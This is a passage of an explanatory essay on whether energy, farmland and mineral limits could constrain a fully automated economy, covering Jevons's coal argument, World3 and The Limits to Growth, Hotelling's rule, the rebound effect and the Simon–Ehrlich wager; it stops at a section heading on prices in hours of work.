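# Energy, farmland and the limits to an automated economy of abundance

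## What counts as a resource constraint and as an economy of abundance

An economy in which machines did nearly all the work would still need energy to run them, land to grow food and minerals to build with. Economists have long asked whether shortages of such resources could keep people poor, and the prospect of artificial intelligence and capable robots has made the question more important. People who expect machines to take over most work promise an end to material scarcity. Sceptics answer that ending the shortage of labour would not increase the amount of oil or soil on Earth.

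A severe shortage can come from a blocked shipping lane, so it is not in itself evidence that a resource is running out. In late February 2026, war in the Middle East in effect closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, to oil and gas shipping. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, calls the result the "largest energy shock in history". The shock showed how much economies still depend on physical supplies, although no oilfield had run dry.

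A resource constraint is a limit on output set by the supply of something in nature, rather than by a lack of workers, money or know-how. In an economy of abundance, machines do nearly all the work and material goods are cheap enough for everyone to live well. The extreme case is full automation, in which machines can do every production task that people do, including making more machines.

### Two tests of abundance

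People who discuss abundance usually mix two standards. The weaker one, enough for everyone, means that all people can have a high material standard of living. The stronger one, open-ended growth, means that output can keep growing with no foreseeable limit. A resource constraint can rule out open-ended growth and still leave enough for everyone.

*The End of Scarcity*, an essay from the Mises Institute, an American foundation that promotes free-market economics, gives the example of a civilisation that captures all the energy of its star. Its power supply would still be finite. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. World energy use has grown by 1.4% a year over the past decade, and at that rate it would reach the Sun's whole output in roughly 2,200 years, when growth would have to stop. Yet nobody need be short of energy under that limit, because the same output divided among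 ten billion people would give each about 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today.

The essay defines scarcity as the condition of anyone who cannot have every outcome they want at once and so must choose. It argues that automation does not end scarcity in this sense. Once bread is cheap, people want better bread, then longer life, status or discovery, and researchers with more computers find more experiments to run on them. The argument is hard to fault as a point about choice, but it has little to do with poverty, because the definition covers both someone choosing between two good holidays and someone choosing between food and rent.

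Peter Frase's 2011 essay *Four Futures* comes closer to the weaker test. Frase assumes that automation has removed the need for human labour and asks whether cheap energy and raw materials, mined or recycled, could give everyone a high material standard of living. He also asks who would control the wealth. In one of his futures, anyone can copy any object, but only after paying a licence fee to the owner of the design, and people who have lost their jobs struggle to pay. In *Abundance and Equality*, the legal scholar Kop (2022) similarly expects technology to erase scarcity in more and more areas, "but not everywhere or for everybody". Resource limits decide whether there can be enough for everyone, but ownership and politics also affect whether everyone gets it.

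### Stocks, flows and soil

Oil, sunlight and soil limit an economy in different ways. Oil is a stock, a finite quantity in the ground that shrinks with every barrel burned, so the limit is how much remains. Sunlight is a flow that arrives at a rate that doesn't depend on past use. People can't exhaust it, but they also can't use next year's sunlight today, so the limit is how fast they can capture it.

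Soil is a base that farmers can wear down or restore. It yields a harvest every year, as a flow would, but if farmers let it wash away or turn salty, later harvests shrink. They can rebuild some of it over time with manure and terraces. Forests and fisheries are much the same.

Minerals such as copper are a stock, but they can be reused in a way that oil can't. Oil is no longer a fuel once burned, whereas recyclers can recover much of the copper in discarded wire if they spend the energy. Using a flow such as sunlight also depends on stocks, because solar panels are made from metals and glass.

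The present economy gets most of its energy from stocks. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), oil, gas and coal made up 86% of world energy supply in 2025. Nuclear power, which consumes uranium, made up another 5%. Water, wind, sunshine and plant-based fuels supplied the remaining 9% or so.

### Why reserves can grow while people burn the fuel

The amount of a stock that remains is hard to estimate. Resources are what geologists think exists and could become recoverable. Reserves are the part of those resources that is known and worth extracting at today's prices with today's methods. The size of reserves therefore depends on prices and extraction methods as well as geology.

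Suppose a country starts the year with reserves of 100 million barrels of oil and pumps 10 million. During the year, a rise in price makes another 15 million barrels in a deep, difficult field worth pumping, and surveyors find 10 million more elsewhere. Reserves end the year at 115 million barrels, although there are 10 million fewer barrels in the ground. A fall in price can reduce reserves even if no oil is pumped.

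Better extraction methods can increase reserves, as they did with American shale. Horizontal drilling, combined with hydraulic fracturing (cracking the rock with fluid under high pressure), opened up oil and gas that had been too costly to extract. According to the Energy Institute, US gas output rose from 740 billion cubic metres in 2015 to 1,074 billion in 2025. The United States was once a major net importer of fuel and now produces more oil than it consumes. Because reserves can grow, dividing them by yearly use doesn't predict when oil will run out, which is partly why forecasts of its end have been wrong. Growing reserves don't prove that the supply is endless, however, since every addition comes from a finite resource.

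### Forbidding, delaying and making dearer

Calling a resource a limit on growth can mean that it prevents an outcome, delays it, or makes it more expensive, and these claims need very different evidence.

Some resource constraints set an absolute limit on growth, but far more only delay it. No price or invention can get more energy out of sunlight than it carries, so the star in the example above sets an absolute limit on growth in energy use. Grids and storage, by contrast, are a source of delay. The consultancy Kearney warns in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review that they are not growing as fast as renewable generation. Engineers know how to build power lines and batteries, so this bottleneck delays growth by years but does not prevent it.

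The oil shocks of the 1970s are the classic case of a constraint that makes things more expensive. An embargo by exporting countries in 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut supplies, and by 1980 the inflation-adjusted price of crude oil was ten times what it had been at the start of the decade. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year from then until 1979. It then fell, and took ten years to return to its 1979 level. The Energy Institute estimates that the world would have reached its 2025 level of oil use by the mid-1980s if consumption had kept growing at the pre-1973 rate. People turned to other energy sources, and oil's share of the world's energy fell from 46% in 1973 to 33% in 2025.

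The 2026 oil shock also looks more like a delay and a price rise than a permanent loss. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), a summary of the IEA's November report, says world oil supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day (mb/d) below the previous year's level. By October supply had recovered to 105.4 mb/d and exceeded demand for the first time since the war began.

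For someone poor enough, a higher price can have the same effect as a ban. A rise in the price of diesel that only annoys a commuter may stop a smallholder from running a pump. A constraint that only raises costs can therefore still leave some people without enough, at least until incomes rise or a substitute becomes cheap.

### How one input replaces another

Economists call an input to production, such as land, a fixed factor if nobody can increase its quantity. An oven is a fixed factor for a household that bakes bread and has no room for a second one. If relatives move in and knead for free, the first raises output a good deal, because the oven no longer sits cold while somebody makes dough, but the fifth adds very little.

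How much extra helpers add to output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which people change the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The relatives can partly make up for limited oven space by shaping thin loaves that bake quickly and swapping trays promptly. If such methods keep working however many people join in, the elasticity is above 1, and adding helpers can increase output without limit. If they soon stop working, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input, oven space, limits output, so fifty helpers bake hardly more than five. At exactly 1 there is still no upper limit, but reaching any given number of loaves takes far more helpers than when the elasticity is above 1.

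If the elasticity of substitution between the relatives' help and the oven is below 1, a growing share of the bread's value goes to the oven's owner as help becomes nearly free. The main economic worry about automation is that robots will make labor nearly free in the same way, and a growing share of income will go to whoever owns the land or energy.

Resource constraints and abundance can both change over time. The household may extend the kitchen next year, and a new recipe can turn a poor substitute into a good one. Even farmland can expand, although the Earth's surface does not. Cropland grew by about 80 million hectares, or 5%, between 2001 and 2023, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Expansion in Africa, South America and South-eastern Asia exceeded losses in North America and Europe.

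### The size of the world economy's demands today

A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, a convenient unit for the rate at which the world uses energy. The table shows the latest energy and land statistics alongside the UN's most recent population projections (2024). The land figures are less current than the others because the cropland series in Our World in Data's *Cropland area* (2026) ends in 2023, even though it was updated in February 2026.

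| Quantity | Figure | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply | 600 exajoules, a rate of 19 TW | 2025 | Energy Institute |
| Energy supply per person | 73 gigajoules, a rate of 2.3 kilowatts | 2025 | Energy Institute |
| Oil consumption | 103 mb/d | 2025 | Energy Institute |
| Cropland | about 1,600 million hectares | 2023 | FAO |
| Cropland per person | 0.19 hectares | 2023 | FAO |
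| Population | 8.2 billion | 2024 | UN |
| Projected peak population | about 10.3 billion | mid-2080s | UN |

The oil figure comes from the year before the Hormuz crisis. The IEA expects demand to fall by 2.7 mb/d to 102.3 mb/d in 2026 and to regain 2.0 mb/d in 2027, according to Cui (2026) in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua. Those numbers imply demand of about 105 mb/d in 2025, about 2 mb/d more than the Energy Institute gives for the same year. Because the two series differ, subtracting a figure in one from a figure in the other would give a false change in demand.

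Cropland means arable land, sown or fallow in rotation, plus land under permanent crops such as orchards. It excludes permanent pasture, which covers another 3,200 million hectares. Not all cropland carries a crop in a given year. FAO's *Land statistics and indicators 2000–2021* reports that about a tenth of the 2021 total lay fallow and almost as much was under temporary meadow. Cropland per person has shrunk from 0.24 hectares in 2001 to 0.19, a plot about 44 metres square. Over the same years the value of farm output per hectare rose by more than 60%, but a switch to pricier crops can raise that value without producing more food. If cropland stayed at its present size, there would be a little under 0.16 hectares per person at the population peak.

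The energy total covers only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it misses the firewood and dung that many poor households gather. It also counts coal and gas by the heat that goes into a power station but solar and wind by the electricity that comes out, so replacing a coal plant with solar panels lowers the total even if customers get the same amount of power. The research group Ember estimates in the same review that about two-thirds of the supply is wasted as heat. Evans notes that the IEA's latest outlook therefore puts more weight on "useful energy".

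Economic output does not have to grow in step with energy use. The Energy Institute reports that energy demand rose sixfold over the past 75 years, while the world economy grew 14-fold. Output growing indefinitely would require energy use to grow indefinitely only if that gap stopped widening.

Enough for everyone is a finite target, because the world's population should stop growing. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) reports UN projections that the population will pass ten billion in 2061 and peak in 2084. There is no agreed amount of energy needed for a comfortable life, but present consumption can serve as a guide. Energy supply per person in 2025 was 14 gigajoules in Africa, 116 in the European Union and 270 in the United States. Supplying 10.3 billion people at the EU level would take about 38 TW, twice what the world uses now, and supplying them at the US level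 would take about 88 TW.

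## The view that finite resources will stop growth

Supplying everyone at the EU's present level is a finite task, but economies usually keep growing by some percentage a year, so each year's increase tends to be bigger than the last. People who expect finite resources to stop growth start from this fact. Thomas Malthus applied it to population and food in 1798. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons applied it to the coal that powered Britain's factories.

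### Jevons and British coal

Jevons used the reliable mining returns that Britain began collecting in 1854 to calculate that its coal use was growing by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, it would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million in 1961, and Britain would burn roughly 100 billion tons in 110 years. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain's coal within 4,000 feet of the surface amounted to only 83 billion tons.

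Jevons concluded that the growth could not continue. He expected it to slow noticeably within a century as miners dug deeper and coal became more expensive, and he thought British industry would then lose its lead. In the preface to his second edition, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible", meaning that fuel might become expensive but would never run out completely, a point many readers missed. Two Royal Commissions treated his table as a prediction and faulted him when actual use fell short. A. W. Flux, who edited Jevons for a new edition in 1906, replied that the table showed why such growth was impossible, and that growth had already slowed to about 2% a year.

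British coal output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). Growth of 3.5% a year would have required 467 million tons by 1911. Jevons was right that this growth would stop within a century, but he misjudged what would replace British coal. He thought wind was too irregular, electricity was not a source of power, and importing coal was commercially absurd. Britain has imported more coal than it has mined since 2001. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* attributes the later fall in coal use to North Sea gas, the end of steam railways, deindustrialisation and clean-air laws, followed by renewables and a price on carbon.

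In 2025 British mines produced just 120,000 tonnes of coal. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026) estimates that companies could still mine about 3.8 billion tonnes economically, enough for nearly 32,000 years at the 2025 rate. Hull's estimate was much larger, but it was enough for only about 990 years at the 1861 rate because Britain mined far more coal then.

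Resilience's *Exponentially on purpose* (2010) defends Jevons by arguing that Britain only postponed the problem when it moved from one finite fuel to another. This is a fair reply about oil and gas, but it is much weaker for wind and sunlight, which are continually replenished.

### How growth shortens the life of a stock

Suppose a stock would last R years if people kept using it at today's rate. If use instead grows continuously at a rate g, then after T years people will have used (e^(gT) − 1)/g years' worth at today's rate. The stock runs out when that equals R, and solving for T gives its lifetime:

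T = ln(1 + gR) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 50 years' supply and 3% growth, 1 + gR is 2.5. Its logarithm is 0.916, and dividing by 0.03 gives about 31 years. Hull's 990-year supply of coal would have lasted about 102 years at 3.5% growth.

| Supply at constant use | Lifetime at 1% growth | Lifetime at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 41 years | 31 years |
| 100 years | 69 years | 46 years |
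| 500 years | 179 years | 92 years |
| 1,000 years | 240 years | 114 years |

A large discovery adds little time when use is growing. At 3.5% growth, use doubles in 20 years, so doubling Hull's estimate would have added only about 20 years. Jevons saw this and cared little about the exact size of the stock. He thought 50% more coal would delay the peak of British growth by perhaps one generation.

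The formula can show that a growth rate cannot last, but it predicts the date of exhaustion poorly because it assumes that use keeps growing until the last ton is gone. Rising costs normally slow extraction long before then, so the geologist M. King Hubbert drew oil production as a curve that rises, peaks and declines. The formula also applies when use is falling. If a stock would last 50 years at today's rate of use, reducing use by 2% a year means it never runs out, because all future use adds up to exactly 50 years' worth at today's rate.

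### Whether efficiency saves fuel

Jevons thought that getting more work out of each ton of coal would make coal run out sooner. If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, iron becomes cheaper to make and profits rise. Investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and people find new uses for it. In Scotland, ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal use rose tenfold. Similarly, early steam engines wasted so much fuel that few people could afford to run them, and greater efficiency spread them across the economy.

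Economists now call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected energy saving that does not occur. If better engines are expected to cut fuel use by 10% but cut it by only 4%, the rebound is 60%. A rebound above 100%, which economists call backfire, means energy use rises, as Jevons expected.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the economy researchers include. People with more efficient cars drive somewhat more. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD meta-analysis of 76 studies, puts this direct rebound at 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. But drivers also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, and cheaper transport helps the whole economy expand.

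Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed estimates of rebound, the share of expected energy savings lost when greater efficiency leads people and firms to use more energy. The average rebound was 58% in 21 studies that simulated whole economies and 71% in 12 that used other methods. When researchers varied the assumptions behind the simulations, some estimates fell below 15% and others exceeded 200%. Estimates were also higher when energy and other inputs were easier to substitute for each other. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings.

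Some statistical studies estimate a larger rebound. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, looked for drops in American energy use that economic activity and energy prices could not explain. He treated these as efficiency gains and estimated how energy use then responded. Nearly all of the saving disappeared within about three years. The method's weakness is that unexplained drops can have other causes. A mild winter, for example, temporarily reduces energy use, and the return to normal would look like a complete rebound.

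The evidence supports a large rebound better than it supports backfire. Both averages that Brockway and colleagues report are below 100%, and world energy use, though still rising, has long grown more slowly than output.

Rebound can benefit the poor. When a poor family uses a more efficient stove to keep its house warmer, it gains warmth it needed, which is progress towards everyone having enough. But the same response makes it harder to sustain open-ended growth on a finite stock of fuel. Jevons thought efficiency would both make Britain richer and bring the end of cheap coal closer.

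### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Limits to Growth*, which extended Jevons's argument from one fuel in one country to the whole world. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, economists and industrialists, and based it on a computer model called World3.

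World3 links population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution, and calculates how each changes from 1900 to 2100. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which is used to build more factories. Other links hold growth back. Mining takes up 5% of capital while most of the resource stock remains, but 50% when 30% is left, because the best resources run out first. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, and food shortages raise the death rate.

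The standard run assumed that people would carry on much as before. It started with enough non-renewable resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. By the formula above, such a stock lasts only about 60 years if use grows by 4% a year.

In the run, industry grows until mining absorbs so much capital that too little output remains to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output then falls, and food production falls too because farms depend on industry for fertiliser and machinery. Population keeps rising for a time, because a young population keeps having children, and then declines as death rates rise. Commentary on Resilience dates the start of the decline to the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population. World industrial output was still growing in 2025.

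This pattern, in which growth passes a sustainable level and then reverses, is called overshoot. It depends on delays. In World3, the damage from polluting soil appears years later, when there are more factories and more people. If the pollution cut harvests at once, people would have an immediate reason to stop it.

When Meadows and her colleagues doubled the model's stock of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology in one area tended to let growth continue until it reached a limit in another. Growth levelled off comfortably only in the runs where people also chose to stabilise population and industrial capital. Meadows and her colleagues therefore rejected open-ended material growth, but they held that there could be enough for everyone.

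*The Limits to Growth* presented these runs as illustrations of how the system behaves, not as exact forecasts. Its main conclusion was that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends did not change. Critics have often accused the book of predicting that oil would run out by about 1990. Resilience quotes the energy banker Matthew Simmons, who read it and found no prediction that anything would run out by 2000. Montgomery's history *The Powers That Be*, which is otherwise sceptical of such warnings, agrees that the book made no predictions as such.

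The accusation does have a source in the book, a table that applies the exponential formula to known reserves. For oil, it gives 31 years at constant use, 20 years if use grows, and 50 years if use grows and reserves are five times as large. The 20-year figure was calculated from known reserves, which can grow, but readers understandably took it for a forecast.

### What fifty years of data can show

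In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of the book's scenarios with thirty years of data. The standard run fitted best, and his 2014 update gave a similar result.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios and found that the standard run was no longer among the two that fitted best. One of these assumes twice the original stock of resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technological progress and shows a milder decline. In both, industrial output and food production stop growing within a decade or so.

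In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the inputs of a 2005 version of World3 to make its results match the historical record more closely. The recalibrated model still shows overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

These results are weaker evidence for a coming collapse than they may seem. The scenarios are similar while the world is growing and, as Herrington notes, diverge much more after 2020. A good match up to 2020 therefore shows that World3 reproduced past growth, which a simple extrapolation of trends might also have done. Recalibration doesn't resolve this, because Nebel and colleagues kept the assumption that growth depends on a finite, increasingly costly stock of resources. Only data from the coming years can test the disputed part of the model, the turn from growth to decline.

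Modellers in the same tradition have since put more weight on inequality. *Human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100* presents two scenarios from Earth4All, a project whose book marked the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*. The project studies how to protect wellbeing for most people while reducing environmental risks, so it is at least as much about whether everyone has enough as about the limits on output.

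Economists' main objection to World3 is that it has no prices. When copper becomes scarce in a real economy, its price rises, so people use less, recycle more and look for alternatives. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex added steady improvements in resource supply, recycling and pollution control to the model, and the collapse receded. World3's modellers replied that the model already makes resources more costly as they run down, that new technology takes time and capital to spread, and that markets respond late.

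The objection is strong for copper, because its owner can charge for it. It is much weaker for pollution, because factories can usually release smoke without paying anyone unless a government makes them.

### Entropy and the steady state

The Romanian-born economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought the problem was more basic than any computer model could show. *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) starts from the second law of thermodynamics. Energy is never destroyed, but as it is used it spreads out and becomes less able to do work. Entropy measures this loss of usefulness. A lump of coal can drive an engine once. The same amount of energy then remains as faint warmth in the air, which can't drive the engine again. He saw an economy as a process that turns useful energy and concentrated materials into waste.

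He later extended the argument to matter. Tyres leave rubber on the road and coins wear thin in pockets, and nobody can gather all the particles. He concluded that complete recycling is impossible and that even an economy of constant size must eventually run down.

The usual answer is that the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun. Under the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system cannot become more orderly, but people can concentrate scattered materials using energy from outside the system. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres argued in 1999 that solar energy could keep materials circulating indefinitely if a large enough store of waste remained available to draw on.

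Ayres has the stronger argument in principle, but recovering very dilute materials is difficult in practice. The minimum energy needed to separate a metal from a mixture rises only with the logarithm of its dilution. The theoretical minimum for extracting copper at one part in a million is therefore about three times that at one part in a hundred. A recycler, though, would have to handle 10,000 times as much material for every kilogram of copper. Modern solar panels gather many times the energy needed to replace them, though Georgescu-Roegen doubted that solar collectors could gather enough. His argument gives a good reason to avoid scattering materials, but it doesn't show that a solar-powered economy must soon run down.

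His former student Herman Daly proposed a way to live within these limits. In the steady-state economy that Daly described in the 1970s, population and the stock of buildings, machines and other goods stay roughly constant. People keep the flow of energy and materials needed to maintain them as low as they can. He later set out three rules:

- Harvest renewable resources no faster than they regenerate.
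- Release waste no faster than nature can absorb it.
- Use up non-renewable resources no faster than people develop renewable substitutes.

Daly distinguished growth, which means using more material and energy, from development, which means living better with the same amount. In a steady-state economy, medicine and music could still improve, and the value of output might rise. Daly objected to growth in physical size, which he thought had begun to do more harm than good in rich countries. In his favourite example, fishing, another boat increases the catch when boats are few but adds little once boats are plentiful and fish are scarce.

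Georgescu-Roegen objected that a steady state would still use up finite stocks, so it could only postpone the economy's end. Daly accepted that no economy lasts forever. The difference between postponing the end and avoiding it matters little for people choosing how to live over the next few centuries. A harder, political problem is that if total output stops growing, poor people can become richer only if rich people accept less or if everyone gets more out of the same resources. Daly therefore proposed limits on inequality as well as on resource use.

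### Running out of room for waste

Daly's second rule concerns waste, and over the past half-century it has become the centre of the case for limits, mainly because of climate change. The atmosphere can't safely absorb the carbon dioxide from all the coal, oil and gas that companies could extract, so a society could have good reason to stop burning fuel while it still has plenty left. Finding more fuel doesn't raise this limit, and cheap fuel makes it harder to stay within.

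In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure on the Earth's main natural systems. They cover:

- climate change
- loss of living nature
- land use
- fresh water
- nitrogen and phosphorus pollution
- synthetic substances such as plastics
- ocean acidification
- fine particles in the air
- the ozone layer

A 2023 assessment found that people had crossed six of the nine planetary boundaries. *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, added ocean acidification as the seventh. Only the boundaries for the ozone layer and particles in the air remained uncrossed.

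Crossing a boundary does not stop economic growth. The atmosphere passed the climate boundary of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the late 1980s, and world output has more than doubled since. Supporters of the framework reply that a boundary marks the start of rising danger, and that damage can take decades to appear. Growth would also continue during the early stages of overshoot. This is a reasonable warning, but it means that nobody can predict from the number of boundaries crossed whether or when growth will stop.

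The boundaries also depend partly on judgments about acceptable risk. The one for ocean acidification is based on a measure of how easily sea creatures can build shells, and researchers set it at 80% of the pre-industrial level. Chemists can measure how far the ocean has moved towards that limit, but people with the same data could choose 75% instead if they were willing to accept more risk. Some boundaries also combine local problems into a single global total, which is little help in deciding where to cut back. For example, excess nitrogen can ruin a lake in one country while farmers in another have too little fertiliser.

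The recovery of the ozone layer shows that limiting pollution need not limit economic output. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes, and the layer began to recover while the world economy kept growing. Carbon dioxide emissions are much harder to cut because most of the world's energy still comes from burning fossil fuels. But in both cases the physical limit is on emissions, so how far it restricts the economy depends on whether people can produce the same goods without emitting the pollutant.

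## The view that scarcity calls forth substitutes

Many economists expect people to find another way of making the same goods when a material becomes scarce, because people rarely want a raw material for its own sake. Telephone companies, for example, once needed copper wire to carry long-distance calls and now use glass fibre. The American economist Julian Simon made the boldest version of this case in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity. Simon accepted that a growing population causes shortages, but he argued that it also supplies more people to solve them, and that their solutions usually leave everyone better off than if the shortages had never happened.

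### How a shortage can bring about its own end

In 1978 rebels invaded the mining region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was by far the world's largest producer of cobalt. Buyers feared for their supplies, and the price rose several times over. Makers of jet-engine alloys then had a reason to use less cobalt and recover more from scrap. Loudspeaker manufacturers switched to cobalt-free ceramic magnets, and mining companies raised their output. Within a few years the price had fallen back.

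These responses work at different speeds. A factory can start saving its scrap within weeks, but redesigning a product takes years and opening a mine can take more than a decade. A sudden shortage can therefore do a lot of harm even if people eventually overcome it.

High prices also pay for exploration and better extraction methods. The world had 684 billion barrels of proven oil reserves in 1980. It has since pumped 983 billion barrels and still has about 1.7 trillion, according to HumanProgress, a project of the free-market Cato Institute. Depletion raises costs, because companies tend to use the best deposits first. One estimate suggests that the cost of finding natural gas would have risen by about 22% a year without new technology, rather than the actual 2.7%.

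In *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019) model an economy in which demand for a metal makes it profitable for companies to invent methods for extracting slightly poorer ore than they have worked before. Each method suits only one grade of ore, so companies have to keep inventing new ones. But poorer ore is far more plentiful, and in the model the extra quantity makes up for the extra difficulty, so the price stays flat while extraction grows.

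At the current mining rate, copper reserves would last about 40 years, while all the copper in the Earth's crust would last 77 million years. Most of the copper in the crust is scattered thinly through ordinary rock. The model assumes that companies can keep finding affordable ways to reach poorer deposits, so it can't prove that they will.

### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of a finite stock should behave in a competitive market. A mine owner can sell a ton now and put the profit in the bank, or leave the ton in the ground and sell it later. If owners expect the profit per ton to grow more slowly than money in the bank, they sell now, and today's price falls. If they expect it to grow faster, they wait, and today's price rises. The market settles only when the profit per ton grows at the rate of interest:

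p(t) − c = (p(0) − c) × e^(rt)

Here p is the price, c is the cost of extracting one more ton and r is the interest rate. Economists call the difference between price and cost the scarcity rent. Suppose ore sells for $100 a ton and costs $80 a ton to extract, and the interest rate is 4%. The rent of $20 grows to about $45 in 20 years, which raises the price by only a quarter. After 60 years the rent is about $220 and the price has tripled.

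Hotelling knew that real mines are more complicated. As miners dig deeper, extraction becomes more expensive, and the rent then grows more slowly than the interest rate.

Observed prices fit the rule badly. Kronenberg (2008) calls its simplest form "clearly refuted by the empirical evidence". A fairer test would look at the scarcity rent, but companies rarely publish the cost of extracting one more ton, so researchers have to estimate that cost. Livernois (2009) reviewed these attempts in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*. For Canadian nickel, the scarcity rent was at most about 5% of the metal's value, and most of the gap between price and cost came from the market power of one dominant company. Several studies of Canadian metal mines rejected the rule outright.

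The best fit came from old-growth forests in the American north-west, which take centuries to grow back. Logging companies bid at auction for the right to cut them, so the winning bids are a fairly direct measure of rent. The bids were consistent with an interest rate of 8.6%, but they fluctuated so much that the test was weak.

Small rents support Simon's side, because they suggest that mine owners do not expect their stock to become much more valuable soon. They also mean that a metal's price mostly reflects the cost of digging it up and is a poor guide to how much is left.

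### What has happened to costs and prices

If resources were becoming scarcer, each ton should take more effort to produce. The economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse tested this on American data from 1870 to 1957 in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). They found that the labour and capital needed per unit of output had fallen by more than three-quarters for minerals and by more than half for farm products. Timber was the exception, requiring more labour and capital per unit than before. Mineral prices, adjusted for inflation, showed no upward trend.

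Measuring extraction costs in labour and capital leaves out the fuel that replaced the labour. The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis argues that fossil fuels, which cause climate change, made extraction cheap. If so, part of the fall in costs that Barnett and Morse found came from using up one resource to extract others.

Later studies of prices differ on the direction of the trend. Margaret Slade found in 1982 that many metal and fuel prices had fallen for decades and then begun to rise, as they would if depletion had started to outpace invention. Other economists added 13 years of data and found no reliable sign of the upturn. Lin and Wagner (2007) found that mineral costs and prices from 1970 to 2004 were consistent with new technology exactly offsetting the decline in ore quality.

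Whether a metal's real price has risen or fallen can depend on the measure of inflation. Standard price indices tend to overstate inflation because they are slow to account for improvements in products, which makes inflation-adjusted metal prices look too low in later years. One study found that correcting for this bias turned the long decline in copper's price since 1870 into a rise.

The broadest survey, *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2017), follows 40 commodities from as early as 1850 and does find some prices rising. Real prices of oil, natural gas and precious metals have risen since 1900, while those of grain, cotton and other crops have fallen. Among the other metals, copper and nickel have risen since 1950, and aluminium, iron ore and lead have fallen. Prices also stay above or below trend for decades at a time, so a rise measured from a low point or to a high one may be part of a cycle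 rather than a trend.

Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, extended the data to 2023 and put the overall rise in prices since 1900 at 41%, or 0.28% a year, which is far slower than incomes grew. The index weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, so oil has a large weight. The slow rise is evidence against imminent exhaustion, but it doesn't support the common claim that resources always get cheaper.

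### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to bet on the matter. Ehrlich had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). With two colleagues, he chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides staked $200 on each. If the metals cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the increase. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay the decrease.

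By September 1990 the world's population had grown by about a fifth, but the basket's price had risen only from $1,000 to $1,003.93, according to Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley in the online debate magazine Cato Unbound. Inflation alone would have raised it to about $1,580, so the price had fallen by 36% in real terms. Ehrlich posted a cheque for the difference of $576.07.

Part of the fall in prices had causes other than the amount of metal in the ground. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, and tin's price had collapsed in 1985 when an international cartel that was supporting it ran out of money. The bet also began when prices were high, after the commodity boom of the 1970s.

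Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59%, with an average gain of 13.8%, or about half a per cent a year.

Part of Ehrlich's advantage comes from the way the bet adds up gains and losses. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $400 split equally between them becomes $500. A basket of volatile metals can therefore gain value even if their prices have no upward trend. The 98 periods also overlap heavily, so they provide only about ten decades of independent evidence.

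Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that each man would have won about half the time. It still concludes in Simon's favor, because prices in recent decades were close to their 1900 level even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) found that only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, after inflation. The long record is much stronger evidence than the bet itself for Simon's view that supply can keep up with demand.

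### Prices in hours of work

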